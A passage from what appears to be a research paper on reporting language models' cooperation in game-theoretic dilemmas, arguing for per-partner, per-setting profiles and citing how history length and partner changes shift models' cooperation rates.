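The total of 63 leaves out nearly all of this. Someone deploying the model can see from the table that it reliably hunts stag with or without a story, that other models often hunt hare when paired with it, and that it needs some incentive to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. For the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, a report should also give how often the model itself cooperates, because the joint outcome depends on the partner too. For the battle of the sexes, it should give how often the model insists on its preferred option and, in repeated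 play, how often the players alternate.

The scores in the column for other models depend on which models were tested. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an agent's performance in games like these can only be measured against a particular population. Averaging over all the tested models assumes that each is equally common, which is unlikely to be true where the agent will be used. A table of results against each partner would let readers apply their own weights.

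A model's rank can also depend on whether its partner stays the same. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Microsoft's Phi rose from 28 to 50 per cent, while Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. Phi therefore cooperated less than people with a fixed partner but more than people when partners changed, and a study that used only one version would miss this reversal.

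The profile should also state how many past rounds the prompt included. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in four social dilemmas with histories of up to 80 rounds. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80. Llama 4 Scout cooperated essentially always in one dilemma, whatever the length of the history. In another, its rate was 99 per cent with three past rounds and zero with five, which doesn't look like a disposition either to cooperate or to defect. Huynh and colleagues make a similar case for reporting how much a model's choices change when all the payoffs grow or shrink together.

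The full profile contains many numbers, and most readers will want fewer. A shorter summary would have to pass the same test as the decision rules in the theory section, by predicting choices in games that researchers did not use to fit it. If a single score predicted those choices as well as the full profile, there would be little reason to report the profile.

Adding models would be of limited help. A study needs about 29 independent models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Few laboratories train models from scratch, so 85 independent ones may not exist. Testing predictions of how each model will play in new games avoids this limit, because each new game adds a test.
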